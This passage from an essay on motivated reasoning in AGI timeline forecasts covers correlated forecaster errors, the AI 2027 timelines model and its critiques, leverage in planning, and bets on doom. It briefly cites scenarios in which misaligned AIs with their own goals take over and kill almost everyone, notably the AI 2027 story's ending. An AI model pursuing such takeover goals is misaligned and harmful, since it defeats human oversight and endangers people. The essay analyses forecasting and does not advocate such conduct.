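$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If 100 people's errors correlate at 0.5, their forecasts are worth about two independent ones (100 ÷ 50.5). If each person is typically wrong by ten years, the average of their forecasts would typically be wrong by about seven years, compared with one year if their errors were independent.

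| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, however large the crowd. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, make the more general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, adding 900 people to the original 100 leaves the effective number at about two. Adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to about three.

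Nobody can measure how correlated the errors in AGI forecasts are until AGI arrives. Agreement alone doesn't show that the errors are correlated, because people who agree after understanding the same good evidence may all be nearly right. Forecasters can also share an error without copying each other. A comment on the post announcing *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to* noted that the predictors in Armstrong and Sotala's collection very rarely cited each other, yet many of them chose the same comfortable distance of about twenty years.

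One of Clarke's readers remembered a case of deference from 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability (the reader had forgotten which). When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. A couple of them traced the claim back, through other acquaintances, to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their agreement was probably little stronger evidence than Hassabis's opinion alone, and he had an interest in the answer. But he was right, and AI reached that level about a year later.

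### What forecasters learn from company researchers

Independent forecasters also listen to people inside the companies. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave some weight to progress in coding and to the opinions of company researchers they respected. These researchers kept saying, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research, and they expected it sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters said they did not give these opinions much weight and noted that many other researchers had longer timelines.

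They defended the decision in a footnote, arguing that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then, so the fact that some researchers do expect it must be at least a little evidence in favour.

This is logically correct, but the evidence may be very weak. AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few respected ones would probably expect the milestone soon even if it was far off. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding such people is 99% if the milestone will arrive by 2029 and 90% if it won't. Finding them has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which raises a forecaster's probability of arrival by 2029 from 50% to about 52%. Finding none has a ratio of 0.1, which lowers it to about 9%. The share of researchers who expect the milestone by 2029 would be much more useful to know.

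Repeating a prediction provides some information, since the researchers had seen several more months of progress and could have changed their minds. People who have announced a date in public may stick to it to avoid embarrassment, so what they say in private is probably better evidence. But any shares they own in AI companies could bias what they say in private too.

Company researchers presumably read independent forecasts too, so each group may treat the other's opinion as fresh evidence. Suppose a company researcher says 2028, a forecaster says 2034, and each moves a third of the way towards the other. They now say 2030 and 2032. If they do this again, their dates will be only eight months apart, although neither has learned anything new about AI. Someone who then hears two experts name almost the same date will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

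In this example the average stays at 2031, so deferring to each other makes the pair look too certain without making the date earlier. The date does get earlier if only the forecaster gives way. If the researcher stays at 2028, the forecaster moves to 2032, then late 2030, and eventually 2028. Deference therefore pulls the average toward whoever changes their estimate less, and the company researchers in the April update were standing by dates earlier than the forecasters' own. The forecasters did say how they had used these opinions, so readers can avoid counting them twice.

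### Why people defer anyway

Most people who need a timeline to choose a job or a research project can't spend months working one out. Copying a careful forecaster will probably make them more accurate than guessing would, as it did for the people who trusted Hassabis. Copying causes a problem when somebody else counts the copied date as a separate opinion. Clarke therefore asked people to say whom they had deferred to and how, rather than to stop deferring. One of his readers suggested that people keep their own impression of the evidence separate from the estimate they act on, but found this hard to do.

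A motive can still affect whom someone chooses to trust. In a comment on *broad timelines*, someone who gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years wrote that deferring to other experts did not lengthen their timeline much. That is reasonable if the experts with longer timelines have worse arguments, but a person could also keep a short timeline they wanted by deciding that most people who disagreed were not really experts.

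People who defer to those who make public predictions may also hear unusually early dates. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the survey medians were about a decade later, though the groups were small and about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. AI Impacts had expected this gap because people with exciting opinions are more likely to volunteer them.

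Sceptics can defer too. Someone who thinks AGI is far off because Marcus or Yann LeCun thinks so has examined the evidence no more than someone who copies Kokotajlo, and a hundred such sceptics whose errors correlate at 0.5 also provide only about as much information as two independent opinions. To use deference as an argument against short timelines in particular, a critic would have to show that people with long timelines rely less on one another or rely on better people.

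## How a preferred date can enter a quantitative forecast

Readers who would rather not defer to anyone can check a published model's inputs, but data alone can't settle all of them. The modeller must decide which milestone counts as advanced AI, which past trend to extend, whether its pace will change, where to start and what to leave out. Someone who already expects a certain date can nudge the model towards it at any of these points without noticing. In bio anchors, Cotra's judgement about algorithms made the date later. The best-known recent model with an early date accompanied *AI 2027*, and critics have examined it in unusual detail.

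### The scenario and its date

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time, Romeo Dean helped part-time, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027. Its AIs then speed up AI research so much that within about a year they are far better than people at every cognitive task. In the ending the team thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and AIs with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months to make its AIs safer, and people survive.

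In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the story's 2027 date came before the published timelines model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. It had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. They used the model mainly to explain their reasoning. The modellers therefore knew the story's date when they chose the inputs.

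The model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do all the coding in AI research. The company must be able to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The simpler of the model's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. In March 2025 the best public AI had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability.

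### How one parameter moves the date

Suppose that on 1 January 2026 an AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that it will automate coding once it can do tasks that take 1,024 hours, about half a working year. The task length has to double ten times. If every doubling takes six months, the AI reaches 1,024 hours after 60 months, in January 2031.

Now suppose that the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the second takes 5.4 months and the third 4.9. If $T$ is the length of the first doubling and $r$ is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, then $n$ doublings take

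$$t_n = T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} = 6 \times \frac{1-0.9^{10}}{0.1} \approx 39 \text{ months}$$

The AI now reaches the threshold in April 2029, 21 months earlier. Other values of $r$ give other dates:

| Change in each doubling time | Reaches 1,024 hours | Reaches about a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | December 2033 | August 2054 |
| None | January 2031 | January 2036 |
| 5% shorter | January 2030 | May 2032 |
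| 10% shorter | April 2029 | May 2030 |
| 15% shorter | September 2028 | March 2029 |

Forecasters can barely distinguish between these rows using past data. Four doublings take 24 months at a constant pace, 22.3 months if each is 5% shorter than the last, and 20.6 months if each is 10% shorter. With a handful of noisy measurements, a forecaster could honestly choose any of the three.

The choice of curve also determines how much the threshold affects the forecast date. A threshold a thousand times higher adds five years if the doubling time is constant, but just over a year if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

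### The inputs to the AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic could choose from several trends. In METR's data, the time horizon had doubled every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, and on another coding test it had doubled every 2.5 months. They chose a median of 4.5 months. They disagreed about the threshold the horizon had to reach, which Lifland put at 10 working years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months, about 80 times less. Even at Jurkovic's threshold, a constant doubling time of 2.5 months gives a date of spring 2027, while 4.5 months gives late 2028 and 7 months gives late 2030.

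Lifland and Jurkovic were also unsure about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were similar. They then allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which made every curve steeper. Both got a median of 2027, despite their very different thresholds.

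Their second method, which Lifland preferred, adds estimates of how long AI will take to overcome further obstacles, such as working without clear feedback. It gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same method with their own estimates and got 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic published all three results side by side, so readers could see that the date depended heavily on who chose the inputs.

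### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the code. The main objection concerned the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time. If $H_0$ is the starting time horizon, $T$ the first doubling time and $\alpha$ the reduction (here 0.1), then the horizon after time $t$ is

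$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t = T/\alpha$. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the formula returned a complex number.

Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The full simulation, which includes the slower curves, then gave a median of 2035, but its most likely date was still in mid-2026. This is a serious weakness in a model that is meant to extend a measured trend, because the measurement hardly matters on the curve that produces the earliest dates.

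Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain why they chose 10%, and they treated it as certain. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months in that year. A longer list of six curves, each with a plausible argument about which data to trust, gave dates for superhuman coders ranging from 2026 to never.

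The critique also found that the published description was misleading about how the forecast worked. The second method is supposed to start when AI reaches the level of the best human experts on a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores on these tasks, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Jurkovic's dates were mostly earlier than the curve suggested.

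A graph on the *AI 2027* website was not generated by the model, and Kokotajlo and Alexander shared other versions of it. Its caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling instead of 10%, and the original version left out the two earliest AI systems, which made the curve look like a better fit. Lifland said the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After comparing it with real simulation runs, he agreed that it was not representative. People who saw new AI systems land close to this curve could easily have taken that as support for the model.

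### What the forecasters conceded and kept

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered briefly at the time and at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They admitted a bug in how the model sped up AI research. With Lifland's inputs, research was supposed to go from 1.1 to 8.5 times its normal speed by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, it should have reached 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later.

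They also made changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest, which accounted for research getting harder after the easy discoveries, added 13 months by itself. Together, the corrections moved the simpler method's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They paid each critic $500.

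They kept the accelerating curve, and by then thought they should have given it more than 45%. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite. They also argued that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project should need to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

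These are good reasons to expect the trend to speed up eventually, but they don't show that it will do so soon. Lifland's own intuition was that substantial acceleration would start when AIs could do tasks lasting weeks or months, but in the model it could start at 15-minute tasks.

Their answer to the nanosecond test was better. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a less capable AI must be on an earlier, slower part of the curve, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In the example above, an AI that started ten doublings lower, at three and a half seconds instead of an hour, would need about 17 months for its first doubling instead of six, and would reach the threshold more than nine years later. The starting point therefore matters if the user changes both inputs together, but this doesn't make the 10% easier to justify.

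Other readers disagreed about how much evidence a model needs. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that its standard for matching past data was sometimes too strict. titotal didn't want people to base life decisions on such a model. Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable argument for building the model, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular year the model predicts.

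### Why the errors do not show a motive

The critique showed that the date wasn't robust. Changing inputs that nobody could measure moved the date by years, and correcting mistakes moved one median by 27 months.

It is harder to say why the mistakes happened. Most of the corrections made the date later, which could be because the modellers wanted an early date, or because they sincerely expected 2027 and checked less carefully when the output looked right. Programmers tend to stop looking for bugs when they get the answer they expect, whether or not they like it. Lifland told one critic that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He was admitting bias towards what he already believed, which need not be what he wanted.

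Some of the team's choices are also evidence against a strong wish for early dates. Lifland's overall forecast in April 2025 was 2030, later than either method gave him, partly because he suspected that the model had flaws he hadn't found. The team also published FutureSearch's later forecast and publicly offered to pay people who found errors. These choices don't rule out bias, but they make it easier for others to correct.

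### Safeguards

Publishing the code helped most, because outsiders could run it, find mistakes and replace any input they distrusted. *The practical value of flawed models*, for example, set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. But a reader who wants AGI to arrive in 2045 can also find inputs that produce that date. When AXRP's host raised this problem, Lifland called it unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend and what level of that trend counts as automated coding.

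Forecasters can also publish the model's result separately from their final forecast and explain the difference. FutureSearch did this in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, where its forecasters moved their median from 2032 to 2033. They thought governments might intervene, and AI companies might have setbacks or might not make superhuman coders their top priority. A reader who thinks these risks are smaller can undo the adjustment.

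Another safeguard is to estimate the date in several ways. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three methods for predicting when an Automated Coder would arrive, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. One still used time horizons, and the others used AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and all three methods gave him almost the same date. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident.

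"Slightly" is about right, because the three methods are only partly independent. The same person chose their inputs, and they all feed into one larger model with the same assumptions about computing power and research. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they count as one and a half independent methods under the formula for correlated forecasters.

The uplift method depends less on guesses about the shape of a curve. In its simplest version, Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would have cut the wait to 15 months. Kokotajlo chose five partly because researchers he respected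 thought growth was slower, so his judgement on this input made the date later.

The most direct protection is to choose each input without seeing which date it produces. Lifland and Jurkovic originally picked the 10% reduction because it seemed roughly reasonable. Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks gave a reduction of 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years gave 30%. With those reductions, the earlier example reaches the 1,024-hour threshold in September 2029 and August 2027, respectively. He settled on 8% for the new model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive.

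This prevents a forecaster from adjusting an input until the date looks right, but it can't remove intuitions he formed over years of expecting AGI soon. An experienced modeller also knows which way each input moves the date, even if he hasn't seen the result.

In August 2026 the forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose their inputs. They had tried not to look at the results first. The one exception was Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs for uplift, the method the group weighted most heavily. A colleague could have prevented this by running the model and keeping the results from him until he had written down his inputs.

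## Planning for short timelines without believing in them

A forecasting model can at best estimate how probable each AGI date is. To choose a project, a safety researcher also needs to know her leverage, meaning how much good an hour of her work would do if a given date turned out to be right. If her leverage is high enough on early dates, she can spend most of her time preparing for AGI within five years while thinking that it probably won't come so soon.

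### Probability times leverage

The rule is to weight each scenario by its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good an hour of work does if that scenario happens. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving early, and an hour of work would do four times as much good in that case. The early scenario gets a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the later ones together get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so under this rule the researcher splits effort equally between them.

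Splitting the effort in this way makes sense only if returns diminish. If the thousandth hour did as much good as the first, everyone should work on whichever scenario had the larger weight. If the benefit instead grows with the logarithm of the effort, the best share for the early scenario, with probability $p$ and leverage $L$ times that of the later ones, is

$$\text{early share} = \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)}$$

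| Probability of the early scenario | Equal leverage | Twice the leverage | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

These shares apply to a whole field. If the field should spend 50% of its effort on the early scenario and other people are spending only 10%, a single researcher should spend all her time on it.

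### Why early scenarios might have more leverage

The standard argument comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015). *Allocating risk mitigation across time* compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, which almost everyone then considered much more likely. If AI took 60 years, many people would have time to work on making it safe, so an extra year of work in 2015 would add little to the total. That year would be a much larger share of the total if AI took ten years. Researchers also have a clearer view of near scenarios, because an AI built in ten years will probably resemble existing systems more than one built in 60.

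Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work people put in. The value of a little extra work on the early scenario, relative to the later one, is then

$$\frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}} = 0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$$

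Here $p$ is the probability of the scenario, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is all the work people will do before the AI arrives. The numbers are median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as later AI, but their estimates imply that work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

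That result assumes that work done now doesn't attract more people to the field. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, and work on the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between and tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early AI. His inputs were very uncertain, and some had only five estimates. Combining everyone's lowest figures in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150.

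A year later, Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning to choose its priorities. Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years helped move the cause up its list. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that so low a probability was enough because the stakes were much higher than in the funder's other causes, which outweighed the 90% chance that the work wouldn't matter within 20 years. He considered 20 years urgent because philanthropy often takes decades to build a field. He had also worried that methods would change before transformative AI arrived, making earlier technical work useless, but this concerned him less if it might arrive within 20 years.

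Karnofsky wrote in the same post that transformative AI was quite plausibly more than 100 years away. Whether or not the funder's later grants followed its median forecasts, he was openly planning for a date he did not expect.

### The case for later scenarios

Forethought's note on leverage, by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that fewer people are ready for 2027 and that the risk of AI taking over is higher if automation comes that soon. But they point out that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, the community would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027.

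They also argue that preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future it saves. They think that future would probably be best if automation came in 2035. In 2027 it would be more likely to happen so fast that a handful of people seized power, and by 2045 authoritarian governments would probably have more influence over AI. Their conclusions depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Where it has most leverage |
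|---|---|
| Research and policy work to prevent an AI takeover | The shorter end of 2 to 10 years |
| Money to prevent an AI takeover | The longer end of 2 to 10 years |
| Making the future better if there is no takeover | More than 10 years |

Labour and money differ because a researcher who already knows the subject can start immediately, while a donor with tens of billions of dollars can't find enough good projects and trained people in a year or two. With more time, the donor might also be able to pay AIs to do safety research, which would be much easier to expand than a human workforce. The third type of work is more valuable if powerful AI arrives later, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and enjoy the benefits.

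MacAskill estimated that the future would be 54% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and Taylor estimated 29%. A researcher who gives 2027 a 15% chance and 2035 a 35% chance could justify working on the 2027 scenario only if she would reduce the risk of takeover by at least 3 times as much in it as in the 2035 scenario on Taylor's figures (1.29 × 35 ÷ 15), or 3.6 times on MacAskill's. Both warned that they might easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

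This uncertainty creates another opportunity for motivated reasoning. Someone who enjoys urgent work but can't defend a high probability of early AGI can argue instead that her work would have high leverage if AGI did come early. People can eventually check a predicted date against events, but they may never be able to check how much good an hour of her work would have done in a scenario that didn't happen.

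Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, argued in *broad timelines* that experts disagree so much that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for the whole range. His median was 2038 for AI that was doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% range was 3 to 100 years. He wanted governments to prepare much more for early dates, but suspected that people in AI safety had gone beyond hedging and were betting on them.

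Ord gave the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This holds only if the book would be equally useful in every scenario. If it would do four times as much good in the scenario where AI arrives within five years, missing that scenario loses half of the book's value. Ord acknowledged that direct work is often worth more now because so few people are doing it, but guessed that a person whose best project takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

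One reader agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader thought early scenarios were riskier, more neglected and easier to plan for. They also argued that work aimed at early scenarios usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at later dates helps less if it comes early. But the same reader put even odds on fully automated AI research within five years, so they believed in the early scenario as well as planning for it. At that probability, the early scenario would justify half the effort even if work on it did no more good than work on later ones.

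Another reader doubted that planning for early AGI was harmless if AGI came late. This reader wrote that AI companies use "this could be coming soon" to justify going to the forefront themselves, which advances it.

### How a plan becomes a belief

An organisation can spend half its budget preparing for AGI by 2030 while thinking that date unlikely. By the formula above, the same share could reflect a 50% chance with no extra leverage, a 20% chance with four times the leverage, or a 9% chance with ten times. But an observer who sees only the budget may conclude that the staff think the chance is 50%. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that a large programme of work on early AI might suggest confidence that it was coming soon. If it didn't come, the field would look silly and find it harder to get attention for the later, more likely scenario. Ord expects *AI 2027* to have some of this effect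 once 2027 passes.

This mistake can spread. Suppose everyone in a field gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and half of them work on that scenario because it has four times the leverage. A newcomer looks at their projects and concludes that the field gives it a 50% chance. She adopts that estimate, applies the leverage herself, and puts 80% of her effort into the early scenario. If the next newcomer infers his estimate from her work in the same way, he will start from 80% and put in 94%. Each newcomer has counted the leverage again, which they could have avoided by asking their colleagues for probabilities.

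Planners can also mislead themselves. A researcher preparing for 2028 thinks daily about which company will lead and who will be president, so she comes to know that scenario in far more detail than one set in 2045. The reader who favoured early scenarios considered this an advantage, because people think better about near and concrete things. But because she can picture the 2028 scenario so easily, it may also come to feel likelier to her than she estimated.

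She has a motive too, since she would like her work to matter. Cotton-Barratt noted that someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will usually look back and feel the effort was wasted, and that it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years that way. She could make that prospect easier to bear by persuading herself that the chance is higher than 1%.

In 2019, a reader of Jessica Taylor's essay suggested that giving urgent scenarios extra weight could be a rational response to uncertainty and still distort timelines. In reply, someone recommended estimating the probability of every outcome before considering how much each one matters. This is good advice, but hard to follow for years in an office where everyone works on the same scenario.

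Nobody seems to have measured how much beliefs drift in this way. An organisation could ask its staff how likely they think short timelines are when they start a project and again a year later. If those working on early scenarios moved towards short timelines while colleagues on slower projects did not, news about AI couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would have seen it.

### Bets on the end of the world

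People's projects are a poor guide to their beliefs, so some economists look at what they do with their money instead. An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because the winner can't collect. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012, in which the optimist pays the pessimist first and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives.

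Another economist, Bryan Caplan, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

Yudkowsky commented under the announcement of the bet that it did not necessarily represent a strong view that disaster would come by 2030. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive. But he added that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

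Another commenter, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Financially, it hardly does, since doubling $100 over 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* suggests that people who expect the world to end soon could simply get a mortgage that defers as much of the repayment as possible.

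This makes the pessimist's belief surprisingly hard to infer. Suppose she wants an extra $100 to spend in 2017 and has three ways to get it, with all rates above inflation:

| Source of the $100 | Cost in 2030 if the world survives | Cost if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Savings that would have earned 2% a year | $129 | Nothing |
| Caplan's bet | $200 | Nothing |
| A loan at 6% a year | $213 | Nothing |

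She should use her savings first, whether she thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%. That probability affects whether she wants to spend money early, but not which source of money is cheapest. If she has savings and takes the bet anyway, she must have some other reason, such as publicity.

Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for pausing AI, had such a reason. In 2024 a member of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. In return, Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to pay. The terms amount to about 21% interest a year, and other members told him he could borrow more cheaply. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about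 10%. He also expected his investments to do well and thought PauseAI needed the money immediately, but his main purpose was to show how serious he was.

He is probably serious, since few people would pay so much to publicise a belief they didn't hold. But the price he accepted reflects both how much he wanted to persuade people and how likely he thought extinction was. One critic complained that using bets as signals makes them weaker evidence of what people believe.

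Other forum members offered to bet against Colbourn, one of them for six figures. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 but struggled to guarantee payment, and had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. So a small bet doesn't always mean that the bettor's belief is weak. In 2026 Colbourn also accepted Caplan's terms, taking $250 and agreeing to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030.

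Even a perfectly designed bet on extinction would be weak evidence of the bettor's timelines. Someone who sees an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 10% chance that AGI would kill everyone, puts the chance of extinction at only about 8%, so she should bet on survival despite her very short timelines.

### Saving and borrowing

Caplan (2026) wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thought believers would obviously do this if they took their own view seriously.

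Suppose a woman has $5 million to last her 50 years, which allows her to spend $100,000 a year. She learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If her well-being depends on the logarithm of her spending and interest rates are zero, she should spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that if she survives. This big change benefits her only as much as spending about 3% more every year under the original plan. The interest on a loan could easily wipe out the gain, so she might reasonably not bother. Most people who expect AGI soon think the chance of extinction within five years is much lower than 50%.

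People who want to prevent a catastrophe have further reasons not to throw a very expensive party. They may prefer to spend the money on reducing the risk, and they want savings and a good reputation if they succeed. Caplan's point is stronger against someone who is almost certain of doom within a few years and thinks nothing can stop it. If that person still pays into a pension every month, they probably don't fully believe their own forecast.

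A person who expects AI to make everyone rich also has less reason to bet on it, because the winnings would be worth less to them. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if AI has changed the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse. If Karnofsky were four times richer by then, an extra dollar might be worth a quarter as much to him. At even odds, a selfish bettor would then need to be more than 80% confident of a boom to take the bet, since 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 × 1. Someone who refuses an even-odds bet might therefore still think a boom is more likely than not.

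Bets on nearer events avoid most of these problems because both sides expect money to keep its value until they settle. One AI researcher bet Kokotajlo, at odds of 8 to 1, that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than his previous forecast. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 could bet on AI's capabilities in 2028 and would have two years to spend any winnings.

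## Self-selection into AI safety work

People who already expect short timelines may be more likely to choose safety work. This self-selection could give safety workers much shorter timelines than other experts even if none of them engaged in motivated reasoning. Shares, colleagues and urgent projects, by contrast, can bias a person only after she has acquired them.

### How a minority view becomes the majority

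Take a field of 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 1,000 expect AGI soon. If 5% of those 1,000 go into safety work, and 0.5% of the other 9,000 do, safety gets 50 people who expect AGI soon and 45 who don't. About 53% of safety workers then hold a view that only 10% of the field holds, although nobody has changed their mind. The odds inside the group are the odds in the field multiplied by the ratio of the two entry rates:

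$$\frac{50}{45} = \frac{1{,}000}{9{,}000} \times \frac{5\%}{0.5\%}$$

Other entry rates give other majorities:

| Share of the field that expects AGI soon | Equally likely to enter | 3 times as likely | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 81% | 93% |

The majority view inside such a group is poor evidence about AGI, because it mostly reflects who applies. An outsider who knew the entry rates could work back to the 10% and use that instead. But each member's reasons are as good or bad as they would be if she had stayed in robotics. In 1863 French enthusiasts founded a society to encourage flight in heavier-than-air machines. Presumably nearly all the members thought such machines could fly. Their agreement should not have persuaded anyone, although they were right.

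Self-selection can also bias a group's average timeline. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's timeline as a mixture of knowledge and unrelated traits, such as general optimism, and people enter the field partly because of those traits. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2050 and honest estimates are normally distributed around that year with a standard deviation of ten years. The earliest tenth of the estimates would average about 2032, so a group made up of the people who gave them would be nearly 18 years too early on average, even without motivated reasoning.

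### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts looked for this effect in the collection of public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala had used. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for human-level AI, from predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
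| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reported that about 85% of AGI researchers gave earlier dates for AI than the median AI researcher. She considered selection, real expertise, and the planning fallacy (people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take) as possible explanations. These researchers were mostly trying to build AGI rather than make it safe, but they had chosen a speciality that makes more sense if AGI is near.

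Grace hoped the shape of the data would show why AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than others. The planning fallacy might shorten all their predicted waits by the same proportion, selection should make their dates look like the earliest part of everyone else's, and expertise might narrow the range of their dates. All three explanations fitted about equally well, which is unsurprising with 13 people in one group and 16 in the other.

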